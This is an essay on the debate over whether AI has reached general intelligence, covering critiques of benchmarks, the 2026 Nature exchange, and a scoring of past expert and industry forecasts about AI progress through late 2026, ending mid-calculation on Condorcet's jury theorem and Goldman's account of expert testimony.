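The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is vaguely defined, mostly in ways that suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI help companies attract public money and avoid regulation. Their example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives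 passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

Jensen Huang has since given them another example. According to R&D World, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but he was counting as AGI an AI agent that could create a billion-dollar app, even if the app was popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

Profit is a bad measure of intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from a very good search engine, or build a machine as clever as any person and give it away. But a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, and some definitions of AGI come from people with nothing to sell. Commercial pressure can also raise the standard for AGI. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues think AGI already exists. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they complain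 that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of an intelligent person, because those would be profitable.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that her field keeps promising too much because of four mistakes about intelligence.

One mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. Journalists said this of Deep Blue, the chess computer, and IBM said it of Watson, its quiz-playing program. Hubert Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

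A second mistake is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a computer than Go, which DeepMind researchers had called one of "the most challenging of domains". A charades player has to act, use language and guess what other people are thinking. People find these things easy only because they don't notice how much their brains are doing.

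The third mistake is what Drew McDermott called the "wishful mnemonic" in 1976. A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what he should prove. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. Mitchell applies this criticism to benchmarks. One was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, so when programs outscored people on tests like it, journalists reported that machines were better at understanding language. The programs had only beaten people at a limited set of exercises, some of which they could do by using statistical quirks in the questions.

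The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that understanding documents as people do would probably take trillions of connections, and that "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell thinks human reasoning is closely tied to the body, emotions and social life, and doubts that anyone can separate it from them.

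Some of her examples no longer hold up. One was a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", but today's LLMs descend directly from GPT-3 and are far more general than Deep Blue or Watson. She also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Her point about names has lasted best, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do.

### What is wrong with the tests

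Mitchell updates her view in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals in mathematics and helped solve long-standing problems. But she calls their intelligence jagged, because they can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person.

Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but some models subtracted five. Every model tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Those models are now old, and newer ones may solve these problems, but Mitchell says that models still fail in unhumanlike ways.

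She finds four faults in benchmarks. The first is contamination, which means that the questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Another is that a benchmark usually reports only the share of right answers, not whether the system still gets them right when the wording changes slightly.

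A system can also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers described a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

Mitchell's last complaint is that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for LLMs. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things a lawyer needs to do, because in people these abilities tend to go together. It is also safe to assume that no human candidate has memorized a large part of the internet. Some test makers now warn against reading too much into a score. "Humanity's Last Exam", which introduced a benchmark of very hard academic questions, says that a high score "would not alone suggest" AGI, as University of Sydney (2026) reports.

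As a remedy, she proposed in a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, who have long experience of being misled about what their subjects can do. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was picking up tiny movements that questioners made when he reached the right number.

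But Pfungst exposed the mistake with a better test of the horse's behaviour, without looking inside the horse, and Mitchell is also asking for better behavioural tests. So most of her criticism is of careless measurement, and someone who accepts the behavioural premise can agree with nearly all of it.

She is also sympathetic to scholars who see LLMs as a cultural technology, like a library or the printing press, rather than as individual minds. On that view, giving an LLM an IQ test makes no more sense than giving one to a library. The comparison is helpful for thinking about regulation and copyright, but less helpful for deciding what the systems can do, because LLMs, unlike libraries, have proved theorems.

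### The exchange in Nature

In February 2026 Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published a comment in Nature arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their argument, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes at some length, goes roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if its abilities are broad and deep enough, and clear cases such as people set the standard for "enough".
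2. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work as a human mind does or surpass people.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Judged in that way, current LLMs do at least as well as many people who count as intelligent.
5. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Johnson explains that for step 4 they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. The middle one is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think LLMs have reached the lower two tiers, and that the highest can't be a requirement because hardly any people reach it.

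Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, rejects steps 1, 3 and 4.

Against step 1, they say that Chen's team have changed the definition. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, as in Legg and Hutter's work, for example, and that later writers weakened this to high benchmark scores or economically useful work. But the practical reading is as old as the term. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and his definition included being usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The same article reports the opposite complaint, from the cognitive scientist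 Douglas Hofstadter, that people raise the bar for "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets it. Definitions have probably shifted in both directions.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues dispute step 3, arguing that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. In the researchers' own study, LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

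These are good reasons not to rely on final answers alone, but in both cases the evidence is still behaviour. Harder tasks show the limits of a pigeon's understanding, and the difference between the models and the people showed up in their answers. Anyone who adopts Legg and Hutter's definition has to accept that a machine with good enough results is intelligent, whatever happens inside it. So Quattrociocchi and colleagues can't consistently use that definition against step 1 and also reject step 3 altogether.

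Their best objection is therefore to step 4. They say that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, are sensitive to the wording of a question, and depend on people to set problems and correct mistakes. These claims can all be checked, and some of the limitations have already changed, since by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The critics also play down LLMs' solutions to Erdős problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, but that description is hard to apply to Problem #1196, where the main idea came from ChatGPT.

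They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This forecast depends on assumptions about how many tasks AI can do profitably, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do.

Chen's team are also inconsistent, as Daniel Story noticed in a comment on Daily Nous. They begin with the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which makes humans the standard. But when critics say that some of these tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues reply that this shows an "anthropocentric bias".

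### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think both sides rely too much on comparison with people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They deny that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale, because there are countless possible goals and nobody has a neutral way of deciding how much each should count.

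Whether a person or a machine scores higher overall can depend on how their skills are weighted. Suppose a person scores 50 at mathematics and 90 at housework, and a machine scores 95 and 20. If the two skills count equally, the person wins by 70 to 57.5. If mathematics counts for four-fifths of the total, the machine wins by 80 to 58. Rankings under Legg and Hutter's formula can similarly depend on the choice of programming language.

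Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI combines strengths and weaknesses in a pattern people aren't used to. They expect even a very capable system to make some mistakes that almost no person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. People also make absurd mistakes with optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that people lack general intelligence.

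Such a mistake may even be systematic. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed pictures of dogs in ways that people couldn't see but that made an image classifier label them as cats. They labelled these pictures "cat", did the same with other kinds of object, and trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabelled pictures. The new classifier could recognize ordinary pictures far better than chance. The first classifier had been responding to real patterns that people can't see.

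So neither one silly error nor one brilliant result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether a system has general intelligence. This counts against both the people who share screenshots of chatbots failing to count letters and the people who announce AGI after a mathematics medal. Some comparisons are still possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. Similarly, if an AI system lost its remaining weaknesses, it would outperform people however the tasks were weighted. They predict that this won't happen while AI is built so differently from brains, but they could be wrong.

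### What would change each side's mind

The critics who most firmly reject behavioural evidence have trouble saying what evidence they would accept. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. People built LLMs and know that they work by optimizing token prediction, which he thinks explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. He says that establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

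No program could supply this evidence, because its code, weights and inputs always account for its output. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, says that such proof is not impossible in principle, but it is hard to see what it could consist of. His rule would also deny that a person is intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every step by which that person's brain solves an equation, yet the person would surely still be intelligent. Training a network to predict also doesn't determine how it finds its answers, as the network that learned clock arithmetic showed. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss LLMs as "just next-token predictors" need to give further justification.

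The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better argument in reply to the Daily Nous article. Inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, which requires using everything one knows. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that the shop may be full of convincing fakes. Similarly, knowing that engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text affects what one can infer from that text. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise says that it is circular to build a system and judge it by the same tests.

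This is a flaw in step 3, since the same behaviour can be stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. How much to discount the machine's behaviour depends on how easy it is to fake. A machine can easily sound like an expert without being one, but a proof that passes every check is valid however the machine produced it. Salvaggio accepts something like this for programming, where people can check whether the code runs.

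When another reader asked Maudlin whether performance alone could convince him, he answered "No, of course not." He would need reason to think that the machine does things in ways appropriately similar to ours. The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in the same discussion that researchers can look for such similarities by altering a network's activations and seeing what changes. But Maudlin also says that nobody understands how people do these things, so nobody can yet say how similar a machine would have to be. That is a reason to suspend judgement about whether LLMs are intelligent, but Maudlin says they are not.

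Other sceptics gave definite answers when somebody asked what would convince them, in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One reader suggested a machine that reliably handles every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction, a very demanding but clear standard. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the site, argued that LLMs will go on deciding cases like law students, because judges often leave their real reasons out of their written opinions. A test could ask a model and some experienced lawyers to predict the same pending appeals. If the model did worse, though, it might only lack knowledge of how courts work, as another reader observed.

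The defenders also need to say what evidence would count against their view, and Chen's team make this difficult. They say there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence, and they have a human parallel for almost every failure. When critics object that LLMs make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that LLMs have no bodies, they answer that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. They 	also accept that LLMs don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Each reply has some force, but someone who can always look for another parallel will never have to admit that a machine has failed.

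Their own definition does provide a test, because it requires depth and not "merely superficial engagement". If examiners wrote new questions in many subjects, varied the details that shouldn't matter, and found that the best models did much worse than ordinary educated people in most subjects, Chen and colleagues would have to give up step 4. Researchers can also test the parallel with false memories. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her mistakes will mostly be there. Researchers can ask models and people how sure they are of each answer and compare this with how often they are right. If the models turned out to be much worse than people at judging their own reliability, their made-up answers would not be much like human false memories.

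## What the record of predictions shows

People on every side of this dispute have made predictions, and many of the deadlines have passed. A fair scorer counts only predictions that were made before the result and that a third party can check. The scorer judges them by their original wording, not by what the author later said they meant.

These rules exclude some famous remarks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but no outcome could prove that statement wrong. Gary Marcus titled a 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and people have quoted the title against him ever since. He replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. The essay can't be counted as a correct or incorrect prediction because it gave no date or score for testing whether deep learning had hit a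 wall.

A simple tally of hits and misses would also be misleading. Events can disprove a claim that machines will never do a certain thing, but they can't confirm it. A prediction that names a year can be wrong about the year and right about everything else. Looking at how each prediction failed is more useful.

### What critics said machines would not do

The best-known story about a critic's failed prediction is unfair to Hubert Dreyfus. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out in his 1965 RAND paper that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. AI researchers were delighted, but Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything, and the paper's wording supports him.

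He was more open to refutation in his 1972 book, where he classed chess among the games too complex to calculate exhaustively and argued that a good player therefore needs a sense of the whole position. If he meant that no machine could play master chess without such a sense, Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second.

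Yann LeCun made a clearer prediction, and it failed quickly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions easily the following year. In January 2025 LeCun gave the current kind of LLM a shelf life of three to five years, a prediction nobody can judge before 2028.

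Marcus has done better, mostly by predicting near-term disappointment. In March 2024 he forecast that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, a price war, no GPT-5 (or a disappointing one) and no robust solution to hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make things up. Nearly all of that happened, though his forecast of "no massive advance" is doubtful because OpenAI announced o3 that December.

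Marcus's long-range claims are riskier. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not be able to do five things in 2029, and said he would concede if it managed three. The five were following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. Marcus still argues that good scores on coding tasks don't show that AI can discuss a film it hasn't seen before, but he now looks likely to be wrong about the mathematical proofs.

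### ARC scores

François Chollet's ARC puzzles are a running test of the claim that LLMs can't adapt to unfamiliar problems.

| Version | When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 76%, or 88% with far more computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 (as released) | about 3% |
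| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | under 1% |

When o3 did very well on the original puzzles in December 2024, Chollet predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version. It scored far below that. Much of what had looked like a general ability didn't carry over to slightly different puzzles.

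Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI stayed low for about five years, but scores on the second rose from 3% to 85% in about one. Anyone who took the 3% as the limit of the method was proved wrong within months. The launch score of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 deserves the same caution, especially because its scoring also penalizes using more moves than people need, and the models tested are now several generations old.

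### What optimists said would happen by now

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the human after five minutes. No program was close in 2000. GPT-4.5 easily met that standard in Jones and Bergen's games in 2025, so his prediction came true about 25 years late.

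In 1957 Newell and Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true 30 years late. The theorem usually cited as fulfilling the other prediction is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996, though few people outside the subject would call it important.

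Simon made his broadest and worst forecast in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Machines could not do this in 1985, and they still can't more than forty years later, since no robot can do the work of a plumber or a nurse.

Predictions by the heads of today's AI companies have begun to fail too. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". No such system existed by the end of 2025, on any ordinary reading of the claim. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. It wasn't writing that much across the industry by then, though it has since come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

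*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, is more useful because it contains numbers. It predicted that the best models would score 85% by that summer on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform* that August, another reader noted that the best score was still about 75%. The scenario was also roughly half a year too early in its forecast of how long a task AI could do. The forecasters pushed their dates for AGI back during 2025, then brought them forward again in 2026.

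The early optimists were off by decades, while recent optimists' numerical forecasts for narrow abilities were off by months. That is a big improvement, but a forecaster who looks only a year ahead has much less room to be wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Surveyed experts have made fewer memorable predictions than the critics or the executives, but theirs are easier to score because they are probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 LEAP forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

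Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

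AI's contribution easily meets the standard of substantial help. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

The panel's event may have happened two months earlier. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that OpenAI's proof added an outside force designed to cause the breakdown, and some mathematicians objected that the real question is whether it can happen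 without one. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem allows an outside force if it is smooth enough, so OpenAI has a good case that it solved the problem as written. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a proof without the force in November.

The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof, and its rules require journal publication and a two-year wait. This makes little difference to the score, because the panel's deadline was 2040.

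The Brier score is a standard way to score a probability. For an event that happened, it is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave it. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median expert, who gave 60%, scores 0.16. The most confident quarter score less than 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter score more than 0.49. Most of the panel gave the event a probability above 50%, but the score doesn't account for how early it came. If the median expert's 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it comes to about 4% a year, or a total of 5 or 6% by the autumn of 2026.

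Nobody had asked the panel about 2026, but superforecasters put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, Understanding AI reports. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full one. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see even that in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

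Another of the panel's forecasts has come true early. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's three lower tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, so it would almost certainly pass 75% on the lower three.

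### Time horizons

Forecasts about software need a different measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring a model by how long the tasks it can complete take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can run. A model with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

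METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do each task and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, or the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and *k* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%, and it is much shorter. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

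Marcus complains that 50% is a low bar, and that a graph drawn at that level doesn't measure reliability at all. A stricter bar would give a much shorter horizon. GPT-5's two figures give a *k* of about 0.8, and with that value the curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. This is an extrapolation, because METR has far too few short tasks to measure the 99% horizon properly.

It is easy to misjudge a forecast by comparing it with the wrong figure. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest 80% horizon (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) that any model would reach by the end of the year. The panel's forecast was 3.4 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, but this was a 50% horizon,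 measured on a new set of harder tasks. Someone who compared the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that the experts had been off by a factor of eight.

| Who forecast, and when | Success level | Forecast for end of 2026 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
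| LEAP public, April–May 2026 | 80% | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| A METR forecaster, January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | 27 hours in November |
| The same forecaster, some weeks later | 50% | Over 100 hours | 27 hours in November |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the 3.1-hour horizon, which METR measured before the survey closed. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The panel expected the horizon to slightly more than double, to 3.4 hours, in eight months, but it doubled in under three weeks. Newer models have presumably passed 3.4 hours. For both GPT-5 and Mythos, the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of a little over five hours. The experts were too cautious, probably by a factor of about 1.5.

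The table's last two rows come from Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), in which a forecaster now at METR reviews her own predictions. In January she predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40. In February Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. She decided that she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. With a few weeks of the year left, her January forecast is very close to the measured horizon, and the revised one looks far too high. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still shows the risk of moving a forecast too far after one surprise.

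People who extended the long-run trend did worse. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the horizon of about an hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours because METR's old suite contained so few long tasks.

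Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't weaken the growth since GPT-5, nearly all of which has been above half an hour.

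A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores them, that they involve no other people or agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Naam compares the graph with AI companies' records of their own work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and concludes that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too optimistic by a factor of more than 100.

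OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a check on METR's 50% horizon. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was roughly two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. In March the agents had completed only 23% of similar tasks, which puts their horizon then at under an hour, so it more than doubled in seven months. METR's benchmark overstates what AI can do in a real workplace, but progress there is also fast.

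METR has begun testing models on work that needs judgement. Its researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The view that experts expect too little

The mathematical forecasts suggest that AI experts err by expecting too little progress, not too much as critics of the field usually assume. This pattern began before LEAP. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, would rise from 7% to about 13% by the following June, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Two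 companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

AI also seems to be improving at forecasting faster than projected. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. An analysis in July suggested that AI was level with superforecasters on one set of questions, and in September an AI won the platform's seasonal contest for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning one contest doesn't show that AI is better on average.

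These examples are a biased sample, because people remember embarrassing forecasts like Simon's twenty years and LeCun's table, and rarely retell the ones that came out about right. Lists of surprises in mathematics have the same problem. A better test uses questions fixed in advance. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 specific achievements. Their median estimate for matching the best students in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, was about 34 years. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The same researchers expected that within about six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, but in 2022 none could.

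In one survey, the same experts were about 25 years too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and too optimistic about its ability to do laundry. This fits the strengths of reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with proofs and much of programming. The experts underestimated how far AI would get with this method. There is much less evidence that they have underestimated AI at physical work, or at research where success is hard to judge quickly.

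A single early event doesn't refute a probability. The superforecasters who gave a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved may have judged the evidence well and been unlucky. The event is still evidence, because it favors a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by five to one, and after several such surprises in the same direction, bad luck becomes a poor explanation. These surprises aren't independent, though. The olympiad gold, the FrontierMath score and the Millennium problems all followed from models learning to reason through long problems, so anyone who failed to foresee that would have been wrong on all of them.

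The forecasting errors do little to support the critics. If a shared false premise had made experts expect too much of scaling, they should have predicted LLM milestones too early, but in mathematics they predicted them too late. But experts can also be too cautious for a shared reason, such as a habit of extending last year's trend. And the fact that LLMs produced proofs sooner than experts forecast is no evidence that the same methods will produce a system that can run a company.

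A missed date also doesn't show that the predicted event can't happen. The chess forecast missed its date but later came true. Simon was wrong about 1985 too, but critics who cite him often write as if that showed he was wrong about what machines could ever do. Similarly, a critic who says "not yet" isn't refuted by later progress. Marcus can be right that today's models are unreliable even if later ones aren't, and his 2024 forecasts scored well because they covered only that year. Later models could prove LeCun's remark about the table wrong because he said "never".

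## How much agreement among experts is worth when they share a method

Most AI experts who forecast progress in mathematics underestimated it. Errors in the same direction weaken the best-known argument for trusting a majority, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the members are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. His jury theorem is that, under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

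Suppose each expert has a 75% chance of being right. With three experts, the chance that all are right is 0.75³, or 0.42. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 0.42. So the majority is right 84% of the time. With 11 experts it is right 97% of the time, and with 101 it is wrong about once in 30 million votes.

No real panel of experts is that reliable, mainly because real experts aren't independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), anything that influences several people at once links their mistakes, even if they vote in secret and never speak to one another. Such influences include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. If a witness lies convincingly, all twelve jurors may go wrong without any of them copying another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions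 where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is normal in courtrooms and in many expert panels. Adding jurors can correct misreadings of the evidence, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading.

### What a second expert adds

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out how much a second opinion is worth. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice, someone who can't assess the technical arguments and has to judge the experts instead. She hears that an expert, X, believes some claim H. How far this should move her depends on a likelihood ratio:

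P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

She should multiply her odds on H by this ratio. If X is right five times out of six, whichever answer is correct, the ratio is 5/6 ÷ 1/6, or 5. If she started with even odds, they are now 5 to 1, so she should be about 83% confident in H.

She then hears that a second expert, Y, also believes H. To get the ratio for both experts together, she multiplies the first ratio by a second one:

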